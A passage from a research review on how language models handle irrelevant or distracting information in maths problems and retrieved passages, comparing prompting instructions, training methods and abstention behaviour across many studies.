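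The largest improvement came from voting, in which Shi and colleagues sampled 20 answers to each problem and took the most common one. Without any instruction, voting raised the accuracy of code-davinci-002 from 72.4% to 88.1% with chain of thought, and from 77.5% to 93.4% with least-to-most. For 99.7% of the variants, at least one of the 20 answers was correct, so the distractor rarely prevented the model from finding the right answer at all, but it often made a wrong one more likely. Voting requires 20 answers instead of one, whereas the instruction adds almost no computation. Even with voting, the best macro accuracy was 45%.

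### Clean problems and football reports

Telling a model that it may ignore irrelevant material might lead it to skip something it needs. Shi and colleagues tested this by adding the instruction to ordinary problems with nothing irrelevant in them. They report no drop in accuracy, although their table shows a small one for chain of thought on GSM8K, from 60.3% to 58.8%. Their development set has 1,000 problems, so the standard error of each figure is about 1.5 points. The other two methods improved slightly on the same problems. On SVAMP, another set of arithmetic problems, two methods improved and one got slightly worse. Chance would produce small changes in both directions like these, but the results don't rule out a real loss of a point or so.

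GSM-IC also helps distinguish selective use from relying less on everything in the problem. Each variant mixes needed sentences with an irrelevant one, so a model that relied less on all of them would fail. The higher scores must come from handling the irrelevant sentence better while still using the rest.

The experiment closest to reading a retrieved passage used the football questions from DROP, a set of questions about longer texts. One question asks for the combined length of the shortest touchdown run and the longest touchdown pass. A football report lists many plays, most of them irrelevant to the question. An adapted version of the instruction raised accuracy by 1.0 to 2.6 points across two models and two prompting methods. For example, text-davinci-003 with least-to-most prompting went from 70.2% to 72.8%. These gains are smaller than the best ones on GSM-IC, and this experiment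 did not separately test the opening sentence, "Solve following questions."

### From a maths question to retrieved material

These experiments involved no retrieval. A model has good reason to treat the irrelevant sentence as relevant, because it is part of the question and school problems rarely include numbers that the solver doesn't need. The instruction may work by making the model less likely to treat everything in the question as relevant. Passages from a search engine arrive separately from the question, often with a label, and a model may already tend to ignore some of them. The instruction could therefore have less effect on retrieved passages, which later experiments applied it to.

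Another difference is that a model can't solve a maths problem from memory, because it needs the facts in the prompt. GSM-IC therefore can't show whether permission to ignore passages would lead a model to neglect good ones in favour of what it remembers from training.

The instruction was also the first line of a single text that included the example and the problem, rather than a separate system prompt. Developers train chat models to give special weight to the operator's instructions in a system prompt, so permission to ignore irrelevant material might be more or less effective there.

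### A rerun on a chat model

Weston and Sukhbaatar (2023), in *System 2 Attention (is something you might need too)*, repeated the test later the same year with LLaMA-2-70B-chat, an open model from Meta. They told the model in the prompt that if part of the problem was irrelevant, "you may ignore that part". They tested random and on-topic distractors, averaged three runs of each, and found no consistent improvement.

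This result and the original one could both be explained if the instruction helps mainly when it accompanies a worked example. Weston and Sukhbaatar gave the model no worked example, and in the original experiment the instruction added only 1.5 points to the zero-shot prompt's score. However, the model and the wording also changed, so the cause of the difference isn't clear.

The model could follow other instructions about what to disregard. When users added their own opinions to factual questions, asking it to answer in an unbiased way raised accuracy from 62.8% to 71.7%. It could also find many of the irrelevant sentences in the maths problems. When the researchers had it rewrite each problem without the unrelated parts and then solve the rewritten version, accuracy on problems with on-topic distractors rose from 51.7% to 61.3%.

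*Enhancing Robustness in Large Language Models* (2024) separates two possible causes of such failures. A model may be unable to identify irrelevant information, or it may be unable to exclude it without help. The rewriting result points to the second cause for at least some problems, since the model solved more of them once the irrelevant sentence was removed. Telling a model that it may ignore irrelevant information leaves the sentence in the problem, which may be why other prompts have the model identify the irrelevant conditions before solving it.

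### Newer models and harder distractors

This 2023 rerun appears to be the last published comparison of GSM-IC scores with and without the instruction that models may ignore irrelevant information. Later work has mostly used more distractors, or ones that are harder to spot, and measured how much they hurt performance without testing the instruction.

Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, built problems with 1 to 15 irrelevant facts. On five-step problems, the share of solutions with every step correct fell from 43% with one irrelevant fact to 19% with 15 for Grok-3-Beta, and from 26% to 2% for GPT-4.1. The sample prompt they print does not tell the model it may ignore anything.

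Those scores are lower than the models would get on ordinary problems. The questions are about invented quantities, such as the number of supermarkets on each campus, and all the arithmetic is modulo 5, so 3 + 2 equals 0. A solution is marked wrong if it contains any mistake, and accuracy on the final answer alone stayed higher. The decline is still informative because these rules were the same at every level of distraction. It was also steeper for problems with more steps.

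Chatziveroglou, Yun and Kelleher (2025), in *Exploring LLM Reasoning Through Controlled Prompt Variations*, tested conditions closer to those of retrieval. They added Wikipedia pages, financial documents and news articles after GSM8K questions, filling up to 90% of the space a model can read. GPT-4o solved 35 fewer problems out of 56, while o1-preview, an early reasoning model (one that works through a problem at length before it answers), solved only 2 fewer. The prompt introduced the documents as "some context you may find useful", which is close to the opposite of permission to ignore them. It is unknown how much of GPT-4o's loss came from that sentence, because every prompt with documents included it. The length of the text may also have contributed.

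In a milder test from the same paper, a model added a few harmless details to the question itself. GPT-4o did no worse, but the much smaller Llama-3.2-3B lost 11 problems out of 56. This test resembles GSM-IC with newer models, but is probably easier. In the printed example, the added text says that Claire is a fitness enthusiast, but it also tells the solver to consider her daily consumption and the number of weeks, which is a useful hint.

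Some short distractors still mislead stronger models. In *BanglaMATH* (2025), a set of school problems in Bangla, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3 each lost about 20% in accuracy when the researchers added two irrelevant details. *DAGGER* (2026) includes distractors that take some understanding to dismiss, such as sentences in which the main character plans to do something and then cancels it. Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM*, used an automated search to find short irrelevant texts that mislead reasoning models when added to a maths problem. Distractors selected for their effect are naturally more harmful than ones from a template.

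GSM-IC is now too easy to show much about whether the instruction works. Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, found that reasoning models kept high accuracy on it even when they reasoned at length. If the irrelevant sentence barely lowers accuracy, the instruction has little room to raise it, so a rerun on a current model would probably find no effect whether or not the instruction works.

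The researchers therefore wrote new questions that would be trivial without their distractors. In one, the model is given an apple and an orange, then up to five unrelated mathematical statements, for instance about probabilities, and must say how many fruits it has. The answer is always 2. Claude Opus 4 answered almost perfectly with little or no reasoning, but its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90% as it reasoned longer. With five distractors, and left to choose how long to reason, DeepSeek R1 scored about 70% on its shortest attempts and 30% on its longest. OpenAI's o3 was steadier, perhaps partly because it reasoned more briefly.

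The written reasoning suggests why, since models often considered the simple answer, then returned to the distractors and tried to use everything in the prompt. Gema and colleagues varied how much the models reasoned, but did not vary whether they were told they could ignore irrelevant details. Their questions would test that instruction better than GSM-IC does, because the distractors still do measurable harm and the instruction is meant to stop models from trying to use every detail.

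## Adding the instruction to retrieved passages

Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *How Easily do Irrelevant Inputs Skew the Responses of Large Language Models?*, took the sentence that Shi and colleagues had added to maths problems, "feel free to ignore irrelevant information", and tried it on passages like those a search engine returns. They gave GPT-3.5 Turbo seven passages, five of them irrelevant, and found that the sentence helped only marginally. Later studies used longer prompts that combine several instructions, so they are weaker evidence about that sentence.

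### Three grades of irrelevance

Wu and colleagues wanted distractors that a search would return, instead of random or low-ranked passages. They started from two sets of factual questions, PopQA and EntityQuestions, in which each question comes from a record of a subject, a relationship and an object. For example, "In what city was Julius Erving born?" comes from the record (Julius Erving, place of birth, New York City). These records make plausible wrong answers easy to find, because another person's record supplies another city.

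For Erving, a basketball player, the wrong answer was Baltimore, and the distractors came in three grades:

- An unrelated passage is about another subject. Here it describes the Baltimore home of C. J. Bonaparte, who was born in that city.
- A partially related passage joins a paragraph about Erving that doesn't mention his birthplace to the introduction of Wikipedia's article on Baltimore.
- A related passage connects Erving with Baltimore without saying where he was born. One describes a memorable game he played there.

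GPT-4 Turbo wrote the related passages, up to three for each question. For the question about Erving, it was told not to claim or hint that he was or wasn't born in Baltimore. The second passage compares him with Bonaparte, and the third is an invented anecdote in which he receives a Bonaparte heirloom at a charity event. The search model that Wu and colleagues used gave these passages similarity scores close to those of its top Wikipedia results, so a real system could easily retrieve text like this. However, real documents seldom link a person to one particular wrong answer so deliberately, so the related passages are probably a harder test than ordinary search results.

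*The Distracting Effect* measures distraction more directly, by scoring an irrelevant passage on how likely a model is to answer from it when it should decline. The score works for both real search results and invented text.

### Misled or unsure

Wu and colleagues first asked each model the questions closed-book and kept those it answered consistently, which left 6,487 PopQA questions for GPT-3.5 Turbo. They then showed the model one irrelevant passage and offered three options: its own earlier answer, the wrong answer suggested by the passage, and "I'm not sure." The prompt told the model to use both the given information and its own knowledge. Two ratios summarise the results:

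misrepresentation ratio = switches to the passage's wrong answer / all questions

uncertainty ratio = choices of "I'm not sure" / all questions

Neither ratio measures accuracy. GPT-3.5 Turbo's own answer for Erving was East Meadow, New York, which differs from the dataset's answer, but sticking to East Meadow still counted as resisting the distractor.

The table gives the PopQA results as percentages. The last column is what remains after subtracting the two ratios from 100.

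| Model | Passage | Misled | Unsure | Kept its own answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | Unrelated | 8.2 | 9.0 | 82.8 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Related | 15.0 | 9.2 | 75.8 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Unrelated | 5.5 | 72.3 | 22.2 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Related | 22.5 | 28.3 | 49.2 |
| Gemini Pro | Unrelated | 5.3 | 74.2 | 20.5 |
| Gemini Pro | Related | 10.3 | 45.3 | 44.4 |
| Llama2-7B | Unrelated | 72.2 | 5.6 | 22.2 |
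| Llama2-7B | Related | 83.5 | 0.9 | 15.6 |

Wu and colleagues conclude that related passages are more misleading, and the misrepresentation ratios support this. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the ratio rose from 5.5% with unrelated passages to 10.0% with partially related ones and 22.5% with related ones. On EntityQuestions, it rose from 3.6% to 11.9%.

But selective use requires an irrelevant passage to leave the answer unchanged, and GPT-3.5 Turbo did worse at this with unrelated passages than with related ones. Unrelated passages changed its answer 78% of the time, mostly to "I'm not sare," compared with 51% for related passages. Wu and colleagues examined 100 of its replies to unrelated passages and found that 73 expressed uncertainty. Of these, 57 included an explanation that the passage had no details about the question. In those cases the model had identified the passage as useless but still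 didn't answer from its training, although the prompt invited it to. GPT-4 Turbo did this far less often.

### Several passages at once

Wu and colleagues also varied the number of passages for GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama2-7B. On PopQA, going from one related passage to three raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's misrepresentation ratio from 22.5% to 27.4%. Adding one passage that supported the model's own answer then lowered the ratio to 5.5%, and lowered Llama2-7B's from 91.1% to 42.4%. The model had written the supporting passage itself when first asked, which probably made the passage more persuasive than a typical search result.

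Listing the wrong answer among the options also made the models more likely to give it. With the same four passages but no options, the ratio was 2.7% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 14.1% for Llama2-7B. People mostly ask assistants open questions, so these lower figures are more realistic.

### "Feel free to ignore" with seven passages

To test the instruction, Wu and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 Turbo one unrelated passage, one partially related passage and three related ones. They added two relevant passages, one containing the correct answer and one that the model itself had written earlier. They compared the plain multiple-choice prompt with versions that told the model to think step by step, told it to feel free to ignore irrelevant information, or showed it examples of passages labelled relevant or irrelevant.

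Telling the model it could ignore irrelevant passages helped marginally. Thinking step by step made the model easier to mislead. Labelled examples did too, even though the prompt containing them, as printed, also includes the permission to ignore irrelevant passages.

One question asks who founded Åkerö Castle in Sweden. The distractors all point to Carl Gustaf Wrangel, a field marshal who had a different castle built. With the plain prompt, the model repeated its earlier answer, Axel Oxenstierna. When it reasoned step by step, it noted that Wrangel had been involved in many Swedish estates and chose him. It also chose Wrangel when the prompt included both the permission to ignore irrelevant passages and the labelled examples.

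The instruction may have had few errors to correct. With three related passages and one supporting passage, GPT-3.5 Turbo had chosen the wrong option on only 5.5% of questions in PopQA and 1.6% in EntityQuestions. If the rate was similarly low with seven passages, even an instruction that eliminated these errors would have produced only a small improvement.

The misrepresentation ratio also can't distinguish using passages selectively from discounting them all. It treats the model's own answer and the correct passage's answer as equally good. For Åkerö Castle, the dataset's answer is Carl Gustaf Tessin, so Oxenstierna was also wrong, but that answer didn't count as being misled. A model that ignored all seven passages and repeated its own answer would get a perfect score.

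A model can't learn which passages to trust from the labelled examples, because Wu and colleagues defined a passage as relevant if it leads to an exact answer, even if that answer is wrong. In a printed example about the birthplace of the entomologist Alfred Jefferis Turner, one passage labelled relevant is about London and another gives his birthplace as Canton.

Training had a larger effect in a small side test of 100 questions with related passages. Llama2-13B was misled 61% of the time, while a version that other researchers had trained to cope with irrelevant passages was misled 25%.

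### NoisyBench

In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on a wider range of tasks. Their benchmark, NoisyBench, adds distractors to 11 existing datasets. In three of these, the model answers questions from documents, and in another three it solves hard reasoning problems. Three more test for social bias and for attitudes such as a survival instinct. In the last two, the model uses software tools to serve retail and airline customers.

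Each of the 2,766 items comes in four versions: clean, with random documents, with an unrelated chat history, and with hard negatives. The document questions already had hard negatives. For the other datasets, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote long texts that echoed the question, and the researchers discarded any that changed or revealed the answer.

All seven models, which were reasoning models from 2025, did worse on average with every kind of distractor. The smallest drop was 7.6%, for Gemini 2.5 Flash with random documents. The largest was 80.6%, for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a small open model, with hard negatives. Larger Qwen3 models were generally more robust, but the 14-billion- and 32-billion-parameter versions were almost equally robust.

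Results on one test set did not predict which model would lose more points to hard negatives on another. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 84.0% on MultihopRAG, whose questions need facts from several documents. Random documents lowered its score only to 81.0%, but hard negatives lowered it to 33.0%. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b fell from 77.0% to 72.4% with the same hard negatives. On SealQA, a set of search questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 1.6 points to hard negatives and gpt-oss-120b lost 22.8.

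Most of the distractors were over 12,000 tokens long, and Lee and colleagues didn't test neutral text of the same length. But mixing several kinds of distractor did more harm than any single kind at the same total length, so the content matters as well.

### How the average exaggerates

The percentages for the overall drops come from the harmonic mean of the 11 scores:

H = 11 / (1/x₁ + 1/x₂ + … + 1/x₁₁)

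A score near zero can dominate a harmonic mean because its reciprocal is large. With hard negatives, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B's score on the retail task fell from 10.2 to 0.8. The reciprocal of 0.8 is 1.25, while the reciprocals of the other ten scores add up to only 0.49. The harmonic mean therefore fell 80.6%, from 32.4 to 6.3. The losses are smaller but still large when measured by the ordinary average, which fell 45% for the same scores, from 48.5 to 26.8. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the drop with hard negatives is 29% by the ordinary average, compared with 38.3% by the harmonic mean.

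### A prompt for searching documents

Lee and colleagues tested Corpus-in-Context prompting as a remedy on three open models. This format is meant to help a model find and reason over material in a large collection of text in its prompt. It is closer to telling the model to search the documents than to telling it that it may ignore them.

One printed reply shows how such a prompt can backfire. The question mentions wealthy and poor people and asks who is incompetent. The correct answer is that this is not known. The model went through the random documents, dismissed one about motor racing and another about a gun maker, then found a mention of a book that calls Donald Trump incompetent. It answered "poor people" based on that book.

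With the instruction added, seven of the nine average scores, covering three models and three kinds of distractor, changed by between −6.2% and +3.4%. The other two were from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, whose score fell 27.4% with chat histories and rose 128% with hard negatives. These averages are harmonic means, which exaggerate both changes. With ordinary averages, the loss is about 9% and the gain about 24%. Most of that gain came from two tests, self-awareness, where the score rose from 51.0 to 83.1, and survival instinct, where it rose from 41.0 to 80.6.

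Lee and colleagues conclude that prompting rarely improves robustness and often makes it worse, but their results for document questions are more favourable to prompting than the averages are. The table shows accuracy with hard negatives before and after adding the prompt.

| Model | SealQA | MultihopRAG | Musique |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 33.1 → 30.0 | 29.0 → 31.0 | 17.5 → 22.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 21.1 → 13.2 | 26.0 → 25.0 | 8.1 → 13.1 |
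| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 37.5 → 41.8 | 61.0 → 64.0 | 46.5 → 52.5 |

Six of the nine scores improved, and the largest model improved on all three datasets. Its overall average rose by only 1.6%, partly because its score on the survival-instinct test fell by 12 points. A prompt designed for reading documents may not help with other tasks, even if it helps with that one.

But these gains are hard to trust because the paper reports two baselines for what appear to be the same Qwen models. Without the prompt, Qwen3-30B-A3B scores 28.0 on MultihopRAG with hard negatives in one table and 61.0 in another. That 33-point gap is far larger than any effect of the prompt on these questions. The paper also reports results for the prompt only with distractors present, so the prompt's effect without them is unknown.

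Lee and colleagues also tried three methods that use a model to improve the prompt or build up notes for it. One of them, GEPA, started from the same prompt and repeatedly rewrote it using Gemini 3. None of the three noticeably improved robustness, so the weak results probably weren't just due to poor wording.

### Random text and the bias test

In one question from BBQ, a test of social bias, a lawyer and a bartender discuss how they ended up in their jobs, and the model has to say who did well in high school. The text doesn't include this information, so the right choice is "Cannot answer". According to the paper, after reading random documents, one model relied on a stereotype and chose the lawyer.

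Lee and colleagues write that random distractors alone are enough to cause this kind of misbehaviour, citing drops from 94.0% to 60.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 93.0% to 33.7% for DeepSeek-R1. But in their results table, both of the lower scores are for hard negatives. The two models scored 90.0% and 87.0% with random documents, and 84.0% and 85.0% with random chat histories, so random text lowered their scores by 4 to 10 points rather than by 34 and 59.

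Some of the hard negatives may be relevant. In another question, two parents, Noor Al-Mutairi and Miguel Aguilar, refuse to sign a permission slip, and the model is asked who strictly obeys their husband. The added text included stories about both parents, and the model chose Noor because in one story she listened to her husband and accepted his view. This is weak evidence of strict obedience, but it is relevant to the question, and the model had no way to tell that the story was meant as a distraction. Part of the drop on BBQ may therefore come from models using what appeared to be new facts about the people in the question.

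### Rewarding the model for finding what is useful

Lee and colleagues had more success with training. They built a set of training questions, some with distractors, some with a helpful hint and some with both. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries each question several times and training makes the rewarded responses more likely.

The usual reward depends only on the final answer, so it can't distinguish a model that found the right information from one that remembered the answer or guessed. The rationale-aware reward adds credit for identifying the useful information. The model has to copy or paraphrase that information into a marked part of its reasoning, and a second model checks it against the known reference. This training teaches a model to pick out the useful material and, as a result, to ignore the rest.

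Adding this reward gave better averages than rewarding the answer alone in all nine combinations of model and distractor. With hard negatives, Qwen3-4B's average was 24.6 before training, 31.5 after training on answers alone and 33.4 with the added reward. For the larger Qwen3-30B-A3B, the figures were 41.6, 42.3 and 44.4. With the prompt alone, that model averaged 42.2, about 2 points lower than with the full training.

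The largest gain reported for a Qwen model appears to be an arithmetic error. The paper reports that Qwen3-4B's average with random documents rose from 35.7 to 55.5 after training, but the 11 scores in that row have a harmonic mean of 44.6. That would make the improvement 25% instead of 55%.

The trained models also did better on clean questions. This is some evidence that they had not learned to discount everything in their prompts, which would probably have made them do worse on those questions. Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate written solutions, used the same data but lowered the average in eight of nine combinations.

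### Longer reasoning

To test whether reasoning before answering helps a model work out which passages matter, Lee and colleagues generated five answers to each question, sorted them by length and compared the accuracy of the shorter and longer ones. On clean questions, longer reasoning went with higher accuracy on Musique and the retail task, but lower accuracy on BBQ and a set of logic problems. With hard negatives, longer reasoning went with lower accuracy on every dataset they tested.

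Comparing answers to the same question rules out the explanation that hard questions simply take longer. It doesn't show that the extra reasoning caused the errors, because a model that is already confused may write more. Lee and colleagues also found that models reasoned longer and less accurately when the distractor was more similar to the question. Longer distractors didn't make the reasoning longer. The models seem to have used the extra reasoning to check text that looked useful.

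Giving models search and calculator tools and letting them work in several steps had a similar result. Scores rose on clean questions, but with distractors the models did worse than they had without the tools. One likely reason is that an early mistake becomes part of the material for the next step.

### An order to ignore noise

Amamou and colleagues used a prompt that ordered the model to ignore irrelevant or noisy information, which is closer to what Wu and colleagues tested. The prompt was part of a larger system in which GPT-4o mini turned five retrieved documents into a knowledge graph, a structured record of the people and things in the documents and how they are connected. The answering model then read material from the graph.

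The fairest comparison is with another prompt that used the same kind of graph and warned that the documents might contain noisy or false information, but didn't tell the model to ignore anything. The table shows the percentage of correct answers to questions that needed facts from several documents, as the share of noisy documents rose.

| Model and prompt | No noise | 20% noisy | 40% noisy |
|---|---|---|---|
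| GPT-3.5, warning only | 83.8 | 79.0 | 71.0 |
| GPT-3.5, told to ignore noise | 86.9 | 83.0 | 78.0 |
| GPT-4o mini, warning only | 79.8 | 78.0 | 73.0 |
| GPT-4o mini, told to ignore noise | 87.9 | 86.0 | 81.0 |

For GPT-3.5, the advantage of the second prompt grew from 3 points to 7 as the noise increased, as one would expect if the instruction to ignore noise was working. For GPT-4o mini, the advantage was about 8 points at every noise level, including when there were no noisy documents, so something else in the prompt must account for most of that gain.

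Several things could explain the result. The second prompt also asks for a clear and concise answer and tells the model to extract only what answers the question. It drops an instruction to announce factual errors in the documents, which could have misled the model when they contained none. Amamou and colleagues also adapted their prompts to each task. The percentages imply about 100 questions per condition, so each figure has a standard error of roughly 4 points.

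In the study's separate noise-robustness test, GPT-3.5 did best with the graph software's default prompt, ahead of the prompt with the instruction to ignore noise. None of the runs changed only the line about noise, so the study can't show what effect that line has. Testing this would only require deleting one numbered item from the prompt and rerunning the same questions.

### Near-identical records

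Some collections are full of documents that differ only in a date or version number. *Study finds AI can use wrong document despite retrieval* (Sugue, 2026) describes a test of this kind, published by the AI company Seekr in November 2026, that used financial statements from the US Treasury. Two open models, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, answered 80 questions. Given only the correct statement, Llama scored 95.0% and Qwen 92.5%. When statements from other years were added alongside the correct one, Llama's score fell to 85.0% and Qwen's to 87.5%.

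With 80 questions, these drops amount to eight fewer right answers for Llama and four for Qwen, and a difference of four could easily be chance. Seekr also traced which document had shaped each answer and found that models sometimes had the right statement but used a similar one instead. The company has a commercial interest in this finding, since it promotes itself as a leader in "explainable" AI and sells a platform for building AI systems (Seekr, 2026).

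This kind of error is plausible in any case, since *FinanceComplexQA* (2026), a benchmark built on financial documents, lists similar failures. Models found a paragraph about the right company but missed the time period, or found the right table but read the wrong row.

Permission to ignore irrelevant information may not help much with such errors, because a model that confuses two years' statements fails to identify the wrong one as irrelevant. An instruction to check the year before using a figure would address the mistake more directly, but Seekr varied the documents across its three conditions, not the instructions.

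Finding the right record was a much bigger problem in the same test. When the system had to search all the statements itself, accuracy on the questions it answered fell to 37.1% for Llama and 30.4% for Qwen. Sugue attributes most of the drop to retrieving the wrong record.

Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* offers similar evidence from commercial products. The researchers used language models to classify 1,497 wrong answers that six chatbots gave to questions about the news. In 38.8% of cases, the chatbot had failed to find sufficiently relevant material. In another 32.7%, it had answered from a source on a related topic with different facts. When a chatbot did find a correct source, it almost always answered correctly. So in many of these errors, the chatbot had no good passage alongside the unhelpful one. Ignoring the unhelpful source would have left it only what it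 had learned in training, which is of little use for today's news.

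## What models do when nothing retrieved is relevant

When everything retrieved is useless, as in many of the chatbots' news errors, a model can respond in three ways. Suppose someone asks who wrote *Romeo and Juliet* and the search returns only pages about Christopher Marlowe. The model can answer from memory (Shakespeare), decline to answer, or take its answer from the irrelevant pages (Marlowe).

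No developer wants the third response. A model given a context-only instruction should abstain, and one given a conditional instruction should use the stated fallback, often a closed-book answer. Permission to ignore irrelevant material allows either abstention or a closed-book answer.

A test therefore has to state which response it counts as correct, because the same reply could pass one test and fail another. *EnterpriseRAG* (2026), a benchmark of workplace retrieval, fails a model that answers from its own knowledge when the documents lack the answer. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) also treats it as an error when a model correctly names Shakespeare after reading a page that mentions only *Hamlet*, because the user can't check the answer against the source. Wu and colleagues instead counted it as a success when a model kept its closed-book answer, but not when it replied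 "I'm not sure."

### Abstaining in all 147 runs

Fasolino (2026), in *In RAG We Trust?*, tested Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, compressed to 4 bits per weight. Fasolino prompted it to answer "based ONLY on the provided context" and otherwise to reply "Not enough information". The questions were about well-known people and places. Each row of the table covers 147 runs.

| Material in the prompt | Correct (%) | Abstained (%) |
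|---|---|---|
| Three passages from a normal search | 77.6 | 12.2 |
| Three true but off-topic passages | 0.0 | 100.0 |
| No passages | 83.7 | 0.0 |

The model always abstained with off-topic passages, apparently because it identified them as useless and followed an instruction that ruled out answering from memory. It could have answered most of the questions from memory, so a lack of knowledge can't explain the abstentions. If it couldn't tell useful passages from useless ones, it would have abstained about equally often in the first two rows, or tried to answer from the off-topic text.

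In normal use, following the instruction also made the model fail questions it could answer without passages. Asked what team Kaepernick played for, it answered "San Francisco 49ers" with no passages, but "Not enough information" when the search returned nothing relevant. This happened on eight questions.

The 147 runs cover only 37 distinct questions, and even with no exceptions on those 37, the true exception rate could be as high as about 8%. Fasolino tested one small model, and off-topic passages are the easiest distractors to recognise. The closed-book runs had no passages, so they couldn't use the instruction to answer only from the passages, and the 83.7% isn't strictly comparable with the 77.6%. The scorer also checked for phrases such as "no information" before it checked for a right answer, so a reply that reported a gap in the passages and then answered anyway would have counted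 as an abstention.

Fasolino did not test the off-topic passages with an instruction that allowed outside knowledge, so it is unclear how much of the 83.7% that change of wording would have restored.

### From "only the context" to "your own knowledge"

Canedo (2026), in *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering*, tested a condition close to the missing one on six larger models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each of 125 questions came with about 50 short facts from a database. In one condition, the facts belonged to a different question. A strict prompt told the model to use only the provided facts, and a permissive prompt told it to use them "along with your own knowledge". The scores are F1, which measures word overlap with the expected answer on a scale from 0 to 1.

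| Facts in the prompt | Strict prompt | Permissive prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Correct facts | 0.579 | 0.627 |
| Another question's facts | 0.005 | 0.231 |

When the facts were useless, the permissive prompt raised the score from almost zero to 0.231. Nearly all of the increase came from questions the models could already answer without facts, where they scored 0.551. On questions they couldn't answer unaided, they scored 0.006.

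The models responded very differently to the same permission. When given another question's facts, GPT-5 scored 0.387, slightly more than the 0.334 it scored with none, while Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.027. So allowing a closed-book answer doesn't ensure that a model gives one, which fits the high uncertainty ratio that Wu and colleagues found for GPT-3.5 Turbo. The permissive prompt also introduced the facts as "relevant background information", which was untrue in this condition and may have discouraged some models from ignoring them.

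The two prompts differed in format as well as permission. The strict one required a fixed format with a list of the facts used, and the scorer read that format more reliably than free prose. When the facts were correct, changing one scoring rule reversed which prompt did better, so the first row of the table can't show how much the restriction hurts performance. The second row is much more reliable, because the same change moves the permissive score by only about 0.005. Canedo attributes the strict prompt's low score to models declining to answer, but reports no abstention rates.

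Restricting models to the supplied material may lower accuracy even when that material is good. *MisleadQA* (2026) gave six models 959 questions, each with a passage that supported the right answer. A prompt that told the models to be faithful to the context lowered the share of right answers from 98.7% to 91.3%, but it also changed several things at once, including the rules on abstention.

Foo, Prasad and Khoo (2025) measured both abstention and accuracy in *Know Or Not*. They turned documents on Singapore government policy into 331 questions with answers. For each question, they removed its answer from the store and gave GPT-4o the five most similar items that remained. In a basic prompt, they asked the model to cite the fact it used and to say "no citation" if it found none. In a conservative prompt, they banned outside knowledge and told the model to say "I don't know" if the context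 had no clear answer. The table shows their results converted to percentages of all questions, with partly correct answers counted as acceptable.

| Prompt and material | Abstained | Acceptable answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, no items | 1.8 | 23.6 | 74.6 |
| Basic, five similar items | 40.2 | 17.8 | 42.0 |
| Conservative, five similar items | 60.7 | 13.0 | 26.3 |

The conservative prompt prevented about 16 wrong answers per 100 questions but also lost about 5 acceptable ones. Canedo's scores couldn't have shown this kind of benefit, because abstentions and wrong answers both score zero.

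The basic prompt is an imperfect example of fallback wording because it doesn't mention the model's own knowledge. A model might also reply only "no citation", which the scorer would count as an abstention. A prompt that explicitly allowed closed-book answers would probably have produced fewer abstentions and more errors.

### Passages that nearly answer the question

GPT-4o still answered 39% of Foo and colleagues' questions under the conservative prompt, while Fasolino's much smaller model never broke its restriction. The distractors are a likely reason for the difference, since Foo and colleagues used the closest matches from the same policy documents.

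*Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) reports a similar result on a benchmark of legal questions. Four models correctly refused 95.0% of the time when all the passages were random, and 81.9% of the time across all the unanswerable sets, including those that search methods had picked for similarity.

In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) call a context sufficient for a question if it supports some plausible answer, whether or not that answer is true. An insufficient context can still be relevant. For example, "Ali lives in Paris" is relevant to the question of which country Ali lives in, but it is insufficient because there is also a Paris in Texas. If the text adds that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille, it becomes sufficient.

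Using this definition, people labelled 52 of 115 deliberately hard questions as having insufficient context. The table shows how five models from 2024 responded to those 52, in percentages.

| Model | Abstained | Wrong | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 73.1 | 19.2 | 7.7 |
| GPT-4o | 61.5 | 15.4 | 23.1 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 55.8 | 34.6 | 9.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 53.8 | 36.5 | 9.6 |
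| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 50.0 | 40.4 | 9.6 |

The prompt restricted the models to the search results and warned that some might be irrelevant. It gave no instructions for cases where none of the results contained the answer, and it required every reply to end with "The answer is:", so these models abstained without being told to. Each question is worth almost 2 points, so small differences between models are meaningless.

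On standard question sets, the strongest models answered 35% to 62% of questions correctly even when the context was insufficient. They already knew some of the answers and could guess others, such as the answers to yes-or-no questions. They apparently answered other questions by combining a passage with their own knowledge. For example, one question was which role an actress from a certain film had played in a television series, and the context listed the film's actresses but not their television roles. A model that supplies the role from memory makes good use of the passage but violates an instruction to answer only from the context.

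Joren and colleagues also report that models abstained less once they had retrieved passages. Gemini 1.5 Pro's abstention rate fell from 100% to 18.6%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 84.1% to 52%. Joren and colleagues suggest that any context makes a model more confident. But these figures appear to come from FreshQA, a set of questions about current facts, where 77.4% of the contexts were sufficient to answer the question. Much of the drop may therefore reflect models using passages that contained the answer.

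Irrelevant passages can also make a model abstain more. In *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen-2.5-7B questions in Chinese, and its refusal rate rose from 2.7% with no passages to 36.3% with ten irrelevant ones. On questions the model could usually answer unaided, it refused none and got 21.7% wrong when given no passages. With the irrelevant passages, it refused 35.5%, got 50.0% wrong and got only 14.5% right. When one of the ten passages was relevant, the refusals disappeared.

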